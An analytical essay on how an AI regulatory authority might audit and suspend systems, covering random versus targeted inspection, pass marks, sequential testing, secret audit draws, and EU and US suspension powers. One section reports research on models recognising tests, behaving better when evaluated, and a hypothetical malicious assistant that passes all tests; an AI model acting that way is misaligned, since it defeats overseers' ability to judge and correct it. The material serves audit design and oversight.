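In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues, doubling inspections made factories comply only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, which suggested that its inspectors already knew roughly where to look. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of random ones, the researchers built a model of a regulator that uses a rough signal of each factory's pollution to decide where to send inspectors, and they estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment. In the model, half the factories get fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That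 result depends on the model being right about how factories respond, but the experiment measured the weak effect of doubling inspections directly.

This does not justify leaving everything to inspectors' judgement. The same study found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI authority in its first year would know even less, because Gujarat's inspectors had dealt with these factories for years, while the authority would have only a list of names, some complaints and perhaps a record of which model each system runs on. Until it has built up a record of its own, it should expect targeting to help by much less than a factor of three.

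The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had data on workplace injuries and used them badly. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. In a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by the injury rates they had reported in a survey, and put the few thousand with the highest rates on a priority list. Local offices that could not visit every workplace on their list entered the number they could inspect into a computer program, which drew that many at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced.

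Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these lotteries as a natural experiment. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, and the program picked 6,977 of them for inspection. They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop. An earlier study found a similar effect for random inspections in California.

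To find out which workplaces OSHA should have visited, they used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent. They fitted the models on half of the randomised cases, checked them on the other half, and repeated this 250 times. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where they would prevent the most. Sending them to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

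*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains why OSHA's own rule did worse. A workplace with many past injuries may not be the most dangerous today, and the most dangerous workplace may not be the one that improves after an inspection. An equivalent score for an AI authority would multiply the chance that a system is hazardous by the harm it could do and by the chance that its operator would obey a suspension. A list of past offenders captures only part of the first factor.

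The doubling comes from comparing rules on past data, and OSHA never used the new rules. The 9% is also higher than the result of the analysis the researchers specified in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, being picked for inspection cut serious injuries by 3% over four years, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the gap arises because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the workplaces picked, and did visit about a quarter of the others later. The larger estimates try to correct for this. Inspections probably helped, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 9% suggests.

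### Why targeting needs a random share

OSHA's lottery also made the better rules possible. Without it, a researcher comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would have been comparing dangerous workplaces with safer ones. But the lottery covered only workplaces that the ranking had already put on the list, so a dangerous workplace that reported few injuries was never included.

In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher argued that ranking by injury rate often sent inspectors to firms that complied fully, and missed firms that reported inaccurately or had dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. OSHA partly addressed this by checking some firms' data. Johnson and colleagues note that each year it also put on the inspection list some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates.

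An AI authority that relied entirely on a risk score would have the same blind spot, and the score would not reveal it. Suppose a score picks out 1,800 of the 9,000 listed systems as high-risk, and these contain half of the 450 hazardous ones. The authority can then spend its 1,800 quarterly audits in different ways:

| How the authority spends 1,800 audits | Hazardous systems flagged in the quarter | Estimate of the hazardous systems among the 7,200 low-score ones |
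|---|---|---|
| All random | 72 | 225, give or take about 35 |
| All on high-score systems | 180 | None |
| 1,440 on high-score systems, 360 on low-score ones | 153 | 225, give or take about 75 |

Targeting every inspection at high-score systems flags two and a half times as many hazardous systems in the first quarter as purely random inspection. But if the score never changes, the targeted programme will have flagged nearly all 225 hazardous high-score systems by the end of a year, leaving it few more to find. A purely random programme will have flagged about 226 by then and will still have more to find. The mixed plan flags 27 fewer systems than full targeting in the first quarter, but it lets the authority learn that its score misses half the hazardous systems.

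To estimate how many systems are hazardous, the authority has to draw the audits at random within each group and weight each result by the inverse of the system's chance of selection. In the mixed plan, a high-score system has an 80% chance of selection and a low-score system has a 5% chance, so each flag represents 1.25 systems in the first group and 20 in the second. The 144 flags in the high-score group and the 9 in the low-score group both scale up to 180, for a total of 360. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 450, the true number of hazardous systems. Without the weights, the authority would conclude that about 11% of its list is hazardous, more than double the real figure.

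Henderson and colleagues tested mixtures of this kind using data from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in good revenue but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small random share greatly reduced the bias. Their preferred method gives every return a chance of selection that rises with its predicted risk, then applies weights like those above. It collected about as much revenue as the other methods, and its estimates were right on average, though they varied more between samples.

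The random audits also provide the data for fitting the risk score. The IRS fits its main risk score for individual returns only on random audits, not targeted ones. An authority that fitted its score to systems it already suspected would learn to find more systems like them. Operators who know that complaints raise a system's score, for example, also have a reason to make complaining difficult. Choosing some systems at random keeps every listed system at some risk of inspection.

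Random audits burden operators who have done nothing wrong, and critics of the IRS's random audits have objected to them for this reason. The less the authority trusts its score, the larger the random share should be. In the example, each audit moved from the high-score group to the rest reduces the expected number of flags by 0.075. Cutting the random share to 90 audits would reduce the loss from 27 flags a quarter to about 7, but it would double the margin on the estimate to about 150 systems. A new authority has no tested score, so it loses little by auditing mostly at random. It should start that way and move towards targeting as the results show where the score works.

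## Testing a system and deciding whether to flag it

After the lottery picks a system, inspectors must decide whether it is hazardous. In the running example, their test catches 80% of the hazardous systems they inspect. It also flags some sound ones, and because the sample contains 19 sound systems for every hazardous one, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

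### What inspectors can examine

The most direct test is to give the system tasks and look at its outputs, which requires only the access a customer has. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tried 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 would make fake nude images of people without their consent.

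Test outputs cover only the tasks the inspector thought of. Logs record what the system did with real users, but the operator keeps them and may have kept them badly. Inspectors can also read documents, such as the operator's test results and instructions to the model, though these describe how the operator intends the system to work. They can test safeguards, such as filters and monitors, by checking whether these step in when the model does something it should not.

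Vadlamani and colleagues, following a report by the US standards agency NIST, list six things to audit after release: whether the system still does its job, whether the infrastructure around it works, how people use and trust it, how well it resists misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Outside researchers can usually only send the system inputs and read its outputs. A regulator may also see documents and logs, and sometimes the model's internals, depending on its legal powers.

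Inspectors need a standard to measure against, and for safety there often isn't one. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that some areas of law have numerical rules for fairness, while much safety research assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Even numerical rules can conflict. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had different false-positive rates for Black and white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both claims were consistent with the same data because they relied on different definitions of fairness. An authority should settle its definition before the first random draw, or it will have this argument with every operator it flags.

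### Where to set the pass mark

The face-swapping study also shows how much the pass mark matters. Besides the 109 apps that failed, the researchers rated 16 "partially safe" because they refused some attempts but not all. If only the 109 count as failures, 70% of the apps fail. If one successful attempt is enough to fail an app, 125 fail, or 81%.

Most AI systems misbehave occasionally, so a rule that fails a system for a single bad output would fail nearly all of them in a long enough test. Suppose an inspector gives each system 100 tasks. A sound system misbehaves on one task in 50 and a hazardous one on one task in 15. The inspector counts the bad outputs and flags the system if the count reaches a limit. On average a sound system will produce two bad outputs and a hazardous one between six and seven, but the counts overlap, so every limit makes mistakes in both directions:

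| Bad outputs needed for a flag | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Hazardous systems flagged (of 90) | Sound systems flagged (of 1,710) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 14% | 82 | about 240 | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 72 | 86 | 46% |
| 6 | 66% | 1.5% | 60 | 26 | 69% |
| 7 | 50% | 0.4% | 45 | 7 | 87% |

A limit of five gives the running example's 80% sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Moving the limit improves one of these figures but worsens the other. The inspector needs more evidence to improve one without worsening the other. With 150 tasks and a limit of eight, the sensitivity is 79% and the false-alarm rate falls to 1.1%, but every system has to be tested on 50% more tasks.

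The amount of evidence matters just as much when the operator supplies the figures and the inspector checks them. Burnat and Davidson simulated an auditor who flags a company if its reported figure differs from the true one by more than chance would explain. For a figure near 50%, the auditor tolerates a gap of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 with 100. A company that overstated its figure by 5 points was caught in its first audit when it reported on 1,000 cases, but never when it cut the number to 100. Requiring at least 500 cases prevented this, but the same rule would flag an honest operator that has few users. An inspector can avoid the problem by choosing the cases.

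### How many of the flags are right

With a limit of five, inspectors flag 72 hazardous systems and about 86 sound ones each quarter. Only 46% of the 158 flags are correct, so an authority that suspended every flagged system would shut down more sound systems than hazardous ones. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and the sensitivity still 80%, inspectors would flag 17 sound systems, and 81% of all flags would be correct.

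The share of flags that are right depends on how common hazardous systems are as well as on the test. If only 1% of the listed systems were hazardous, the same test with the same limit would flag about 14 hazardous systems and 89 sound ones, and one flag in seven would be right. In the earlier example of a risk score, where 225 of the 1,800 high-score systems are hazardous, the test would flag 180 hazardous systems and 79 sound ones, and 70% of the flags would be right. A system picked at random that fails the test is therefore less likely to be hazardous than a high-score system that fails it, and the authority should want more confirmation before acting against the randomly picked system.

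The cheapest way to confirm the flags is to test the flagged systems again. Suppose the authority gives each of the 158 a second, independent round of 100 tasks and suspends only those that fail both rounds. About 58 hazardous systems and 4 sound ones would fail again. The share of correct flags would rise to 93%, but 14 hazardous systems that failed the first round would not be suspended, and the overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%.

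A longer second round avoids most of that loss. With 300 tasks and a limit of 11 bad outputs, 99% of the hazardous systems would fail again, and so would 4% of the sound ones. The authority would flag about 71 hazardous systems and 4 sound ones. The second round would raise the quarter's total of 180,000 tasks by about 25%, half the increase from giving every system 150 tasks, and it would leave 4 wrong flags instead of 19.

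All this assumes that a sound system that fails once is no more likely than any other sound system to fail again. But some false alarms have a lasting cause. For example, a hospital assistant may discuss drug doses that are fine for a doctor to read but that count as dangerous advice under the scoring rules. If 34 of the 86 false alarms arose this way, a second test with the same rules would flag all 34 again, and only two thirds of the final flags would be right. The second test should therefore use different tasks and, if possible, a different scorer or a person who reads the disputed outputs.

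A sound listed system has a 20% chance of inspection each quarter and a 5% chance of a false alarm if inspected, so its chance of a wrong flag is 1% a quarter. Across all sound listed systems, an authority that does not retest would raise about 340 wrong flags a year.

### Stopping a test early

An inspector has little reason to give another 95 tasks to a system that misbehaves on its first five. But one who checks the results after every task and stops when they look bad enough will flag more sound systems than planned, because each check is another chance for bad luck to make a sound system look unsound. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

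Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. Zhou and colleagues use a kind that works like betting. The inspector starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each task, bets that the system will misbehave. The odds are fair if the system is sound. In the example above, the stake grows by a factor of 3⅓ (the ratio of 1/15 to 1/50) whenever the system misbehaves, and shrinks by a factor of 1.05 whenever it behaves. If the system is sound, the inspector can expect to have a stake of 1 at any time:

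(1/50) × 3⅓ + (49/50) / 1.05 = 1

Someone playing a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20. The inspector can therefore flag the system as soon as the stake has grown 20-fold, and the false-alarm rate will be at most 5%, however often they look and whenever they stop testing. For a 1% rate, the stake has to grow 100-fold.

With these numbers, inspectors can stop and flag the system after three bad outputs in the first 15 tasks, four in the first 41, five in the first 66 or six in the first 92. The drawback of being able to stop early is that five bad outputs spread over 100 tasks, which were enough under the fixed limit, are not enough here. But inspectors can catch very bad systems quickly, since one that misbehaves on a fifth of its tasks would usually reach the limit within about 20 tasks.

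The method also lets the inspector choose each task based on earlier ones and focus on areas where the system seems weak. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the researchers' pass mark of 83%. Agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, so a test of the average would have missed the weak ones. The automated auditor did not know the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those where the model did badly. In separate simulations with science questions, an auditor that already knew where the fault lay needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove it.

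Passing a system takes longer than flagging it. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the auditor sets a budget of tasks in advance. They prove that no valid procedure can give meaningful grounds for a pass before the auditor has used up that budget, because the auditor might still find a fault. A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a fault. The statistics were correct for those audits, but a reader could easily take a pass as proof that the system was sound.

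An inspector who looks for weak spots cannot use the results to estimate how often the system misbehaves in general, because the tasks are not typical. The authority can still count how many of the randomly drawn systems fail, as long as inspectors test them all by the same method.

### Keeping the draw secret

The company that escaped detection in Burnat and Davidson's simulation did so because it knew the audit dates. The auditor picked four of twelve reporting rounds at random. The company reported honestly in those four and overstated its figure by 5 points in the other eight, so the audits showed no gap.

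The researchers then kept the same lottery but hid its result. A company that overstated its figure in every round now showed the full 5-point gap when audited, and the auditor caught it after 1.3 rounds on average. Another company guessed its own set of four rounds and reported honestly in those, and the auditor caught it after 2.1 rounds on average. The draw was random in both versions, so the difference came entirely from secrecy.

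Air pollution data provide evidence from real behaviour. Many monitoring stations in the United States do not run every day, because a technician has to collect a filter after each measurement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes their schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which cover every day, to measure pollution around 1,193 stations that ran one day in six between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed about level over the five days without measurements and dropped sharply on the sixth.

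A gap of 1.6% is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it was much larger in counties at risk of exceeding the federal limit, which brings costly controls. The gap was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day. When a station shut down, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the former measuring days, which suggests that someone had been holding pollution down on those days. Local governments may be part of the explanation, since on days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to cut pollution.

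The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later examined the same problem. It found that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher when stations on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Zou had found no significant gap at such stations in the earlier years. Of 423 stations with intermittent schedules, 151 (36%) had worse air on average when they were off, compared with 22 of 609 daily stations (4%). For 18% of the stations with worse air when off, counting the pollution on off days would have turned a pass under the federal limit into a failure.

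Industry representatives told the EPA that planning production around the monitors would not be profitable for factories, and the Inspector General's analysis does not prove deliberate cheating at any particular station. The office still recommended that the EPA restrict the calendar to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and the EPA agreed. The office also recommended regular checks against other pollution data. Pollution was about 4% higher even when stations scheduled to run every day were off. One possible reason is that local agencies schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, which hiding the calendar would not prevent.

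An AI authority can publish how it draws the sample and each system's chance of selection, but it should keep the names of the selected systems secret until the inspection begins. Inspectors of hosted services can sign up as ordinary customers and finish testing the outputs before the operator knows about the inspection. They have to contact the operator for logs and documents, but they can ask for records from the weeks before that contact. The air pollution results suggest that operators close to the pass mark are most likely to prepare for an inspection, because they have the most to gain from a brief improvement.

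### Systems that behave differently under test

Secrecy stops the operator from preparing, but the system may still behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The reason is often innocent, since test tasks are tidy and short while real users are vague, persistent or upset. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Whether the user's message was phrased as a question shifted the result by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale.

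In other cases the operator deliberately makes the system behave differently when tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. In November 2026, *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*, in International Business Times Australia, reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like pet-photo editors or language tutors but offered some users tools for making sexual images of real people. Apple removed 19 of the apps and said they had changed after passing its review. Researchers at the European non-profit AI Forensics found the network's extent by examining the apps' code. An inspector who tested only the outputs, as an ordinary user in a place where the tools did not appear, could have passed every app.

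The model itself may also react to signs that it is in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect recent evidence from AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns indicating that a model was treating a task as a test in about 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, 16% of a safety test about destructive code, and under 1% of real conversations. Models rarely mention that they might be in a test. In one safety evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts.

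Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of how this could affect a regulator. A model misbehaves in 5% of tests and passes because the safety limit is 10%. If being tested suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the model misbehaves 25% of the time in use, two and a half times the limit.

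More tests of the same kind will not expose a system that can recognise tests and behaves well in them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant with an even chance of being malicious. If a malicious assistant would write unsafe code 1% of the time in both tests and real use, passing all 1,000 tests reduces the chance that the assistant is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. If a malicious assistant can tell tests from real use and behaves well in tests, the chance is still one half after it passes them all.

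The analysis also covers an assistant that cannot tell tests from real use and chooses how often to misbehave. Its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it would write about ten pieces of unsafe code in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore help even when they fail to catch a malicious model, because they force it to misbehave rarely. The calculation assumes an idealised schemer and does not describe any existing model, but the arithmetic for a clean test record applies to any system that behaves differently in tests, whatever the reason.

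As with the quarterly rounds, repeating a test does nothing about hazardous systems that always pass it, whether the test does not cover their fault or they behave well in tests. It does add false alarms, as the figures show for inspectors who test each system several times and flag it if it fails even once:

| Tests per system | Caught if the test can detect every fault | Caught if 10% of hazardous systems always pass | Caught if 20% always pass | Sound systems wrongly flagged |
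|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 89% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 80% | 14% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90% | 80% | 23% |

If the same 20% of hazardous systems always pass, repeating the test adds false alarms without finding more hazards. To check for this, the authority can retest some of the systems that passed using a different method, such as a long inspection of the code and logs. If the new method finds many faults that the first missed, the authority should lower its estimate of the first test's sensitivity.

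Vishwarupe and colleagues propose checking whether a system behaves differently in tests by giving it the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and comparing the results. Averaging over both forms hides the difference, because a system that misbehaves half the time in each has the same average as one that always misbehaves in one form and never in the other. The scorer has to apply the same rules to both forms, or a change in scoring will look like a change in behaviour. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no ordinary form to compare with.

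Logs of real use avoid this problem because the system was not being tested when it produced them. In the running example, an inspector could score 100 logged conversations by the same rules as the 100 test tasks and look for systems that pass the test but fail on the logs. Logs show how a system responds to a dangerous request only if a user has made one, so they are most useful for common faults and least useful for rare, severe ones. The inspector should draw the conversations at random from the complete record, since an operator who picks them can leave out the bad ones.

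## Ordering a suspension

In the running example, the authority has about 75 confirmed flags a quarter after the longer second test, and about 71 of them are on hazardous systems. For each flag, the authority has to decide how soon the operator must act, whether the order also covers other systems, and whether the system must stop altogether or can keep running with restrictions.

### Restricting a system or stopping it

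O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up what was probably the first systematic list of ways to limit a model already in use. They borrowed the approach from cybersecurity teams that respond to break-ins, and sorted the measures into five groups. For the hospital's triage assistant, these might look as follows:

| Correction | At the hospital | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
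| Restrict users | Only senior nurses keep access | A fault that affects every user remains |
| Limit how often people can use it | A cap on queries per hour | Each answer is as bad as before |
| Restrict capabilities | A filter blocks advice on drug doses | Some requests may get past the filter |
| Restrict uses | Staff may draft notes with it but not rank patients | Somebody has to check what staff do |
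| Shut down | The service stops and nurses take over | Patients wait longer if the hospital is short of staff |

A developer can combine these, for example by filtering answers for the public while leaving auditors with full access. Shutdown can also range from taking a model off the market to deleting it.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to shut models down as more products depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, within three days, before many businesses relied on either. Stopping a model that thousands of products use would break those products, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks with customers in advance, such as an older model or human staff, and to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts.

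The list by O'Brien and colleagues was advice to companies. Since then, the European Union has given public authorities the power to order many of the same measures, and a bill in the US Congress would do so for the most powerful models. The measures depend on a developer who controls access to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues call them largely unenforceable for open-weight models. To stop a private copy, the authority has to find whoever runs it and send them the order.

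### What European authorities can order

The EU's AI Act takes many of its enforcement powers from a 2019 regulation on product safety. *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies that regulation to AI systems as if they were products, and to everyone from the company that supplies a system to the organisation that uses it. The 2019 regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets national authorities open investigations on their own initiative, inspect premises without warning, and buy products under a cover identity, which would permit the secret testing that random audits need.

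However, an authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights before formally evaluating it, according to *Article 79* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the Act. Systems are therefore not chosen for evaluation at random in Europe. But a failed random test would probably count as sufficient reason, so an authority could test randomly chosen systems and then formally evaluate those that fail.

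If the evaluation shows a breach, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. It must normally first give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the company then does too little, the authority must restrict the system or ban it provisionally. A system can therefore stay in use for about five weeks after the authority finds a breach, or longer if the authority allows more than the minimum time to respond.

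In the running example, a listed hazardous system runs for about 19 months on average before inspectors flag it, so five more weeks for a fair hearing adds about 6% to that time. That is a small delay for an ordinary fault, but far too long for one that could kill someone tomorrow. In urgent cases the authority can suspend the system first, as long as it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the order.

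A provisional ban applies in one country, and that country's authority must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified. The period is 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

These powers are of limited use until there are duties to breach, and the main high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The face-swapping apps that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested are an obvious target. Such an app could now fail a random test in the EU and receive a recall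 order.

The Omnibus left Articles 74, 79, 92 and 93 unchanged, but it rewrote Article 75, which sets out who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now the sole enforcer for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority found a fault in such a system through a random audit, it would have to ask the AI Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than a round of audits.

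The AI Office may use its powers without a complaint and before it opens an investigation, so the law does not seem to rule out random audits. Forced entry would be harder to justify where national law requires a judge's permission, because the judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach, and random selection gives no grounds for suspicion. But the Office can order a company to give access to its systems, so inspectors could probably do most random audits without entering a building.

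Different rules apply to general-purpose models. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. Model evaluations therefore also need a trigger. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept the provider's promises to reduce the risk and make them binding.

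The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, adds procedural details. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (its trained parameters). It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal which tests the evaluators ran. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. The regulation sets no end date for such a ban. Before fining a provider, by contrast, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

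The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it first used them formally on 29 August. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, it sent two sets of requests for information. One asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set involved testing a model, but if the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model and, in serious cases, restrict it in the EU.

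### What American law would allow

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful models. According to the law firm Cooley, SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, including a duty to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The audits are scheduled, and the developer chooses the auditor. The developer must publish a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley mentions no power to suspend a model after a bad report, but warns that a report could become evidence in an enforcement case.

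The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a power to order suspensions. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months. The Department of Commerce could also require assessments at other times, for instance after a serious incident. So few companies would qualify that checking all of them makes more sense than choosing some at random, though the department could choose at random which of the verifiers' findings to have checked again.

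A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary could limit a restriction to particular users, purposes or channels of access, much as in O'Brien and colleagues' list, and could also restrict the developer's internal use. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would not qualify, and probably few of the 71 hazardous systems in the running example would either.

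Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a failed audit would at most be evidence in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first and a court could review the decision later. Requiring a court's approval first better protects a company from a hasty or politically motivated shutdown, but the model stays in use while the judge considers the case.

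The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including independent audits. If it passed, it would probably displace Illinois's audits, possibly before the first one took place.

### Suspending now or waiting

Within these limits, an authority with a flagged system can make two mistakes. It can stop a sound system, or it can let a hazardous one run. A simple rule weighs them against each other:

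suspend when p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the system is hazardous, H is the harm a suspension would prevent if the system is hazardous, and C is the loss from stopping a sound system, mainly the service its users go without. Users lose that service whether or not the system is hazardous, so only H is weighted by p.

After the first test, 46% of the flags in the running example are correct. The authority should then suspend a flagged system only if the harm from leaving a faulty system running would be more than about 2.2 times (1/0.46) the loss from suspending it. After the longer second test, 95% of the flags are correct, and the harm only has to be slightly larger than the loss. The number of users matters less than how bad the fault is and how easily users can do without the system. A popular chatbot can do more harm than an obscure one, but suspending it also takes a service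 away from more people.

The rule can also compare a full suspension with a restriction. Suppose a hazardous system does 100 units of harm a week, and its service is worth 30 units a week to its users. If p is the probability that the system is hazardous, a full suspension gains 100p − 30 units a week on average. A filter that prevents half the harm and loses a fifth of the service's value gains 50p − 6.

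| Evidence against the system | Probability that it is hazardous | Weekly gain from full suspension | Weekly gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test, if 1% of listed systems are hazardous | 14% | −16 | +1 |
| One failed test, if 5% are hazardous | 46% | +16 | +17 |
| One failed test of a system with a high risk score | 70% | +40 | +29 |
| Two failed tests, the second one longer | 95% | +65 | +42 |

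When the evidence is weak, the filter is worth having, but a suspension does more harm than good. Suspension is clearly better when the evidence is strong, and at 46%, the running example's figure after one test, the two options are nearly equal. A filter that prevented 90% of the harm at the same cost would be better than suspension in every row, so inspectors should look for such a fix before ordering a shutdown.

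The gains in the table build up while the authority waits for more evidence. If the second test took two weeks and the authority stopped all 158 flagged systems in the meantime, it would avoid 14,400 units of harm from the 72 hazardous ones, and users would lose 9,480 units. About 86 sound systems would be needlessly out of service for those two weeks. The filter would have a slightly higher net gain, about 5,300 units against 4,900, and would leave those 86 running.

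The European timetable gives the company 10 working days, or two weeks, to respond, which leaves time for the second test. But by default the system runs unrestricted during those two weeks, which is the worst of the three options here. To impose even a filter sooner, the authority would have to argue that the case was urgent, which is hard when the flag is more likely to be wrong than right. It could instead ask the operator to add the filter voluntarily during the second test.

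All this depends on H and C, which the authority can only estimate. If the hospital would fall back on an overworked nurse, stopping the triage assistant may harm patients, and C could exceed H. If users would switch to an untested rival, H is smaller than it looks. The authority might do better to agree on rough values for each type of system in advance than to argue about them after each flag.

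The rule also implies that a small chance of a very large harm can justify a suspension. If the harm would be 200 times the cost, a probability of 1% is enough. The 2019 regulation is broadly consistent with this, since authorities must consider both the nature of a hazard and its likelihood when they decide whether a risk is serious, and must take costs into account by keeping measures proportionate. The FRONTIER Act comes even closer to the rule, because it defines adequate safety as benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk, given their size and probability. But an emergency order also requires the risk to be imminent, so a large but distant risk would not be enough. A court that had to approve a suspension in advance might be stricter still. If it required proof that a system was more likely than not to be hazardous, a flag with a 46% chance of being right would fail however large the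 potential harm.

### How many systems one order should cover

If the hospital's assistant fails, the authority can stop that assistant, everything the hospital runs, or every deployment of the same model version. The choice should depend on the cause of the failure. If the hospital switched off a safety filter, its other systems are suspect but other hospitals' systems are not. If the model itself is at fault, other hospitals' deployments of it may be suspect, while this hospital's other systems may not be.

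The rule for a single system also applies to untested copies of the same version, with p now the chance that each copy is hazardous. With the values above, stopping an untested copy is worthwhile if that chance is above 30%. The authority can estimate the chance by testing a random sample of copies. Suppose inspectors test 20 other copies and flag 8. Since the test catches 80% of hazardous systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the estimated hazardous share is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 47%. That would justify stopping the version everywhere while inspectors test the rest. If they flagged only 3 of the 20, the estimate would be 13%, and the authority should act only against the copies that failed. Estimates from 20 tests are rough, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points in the first case, so a result close to 30% would call for more tests.

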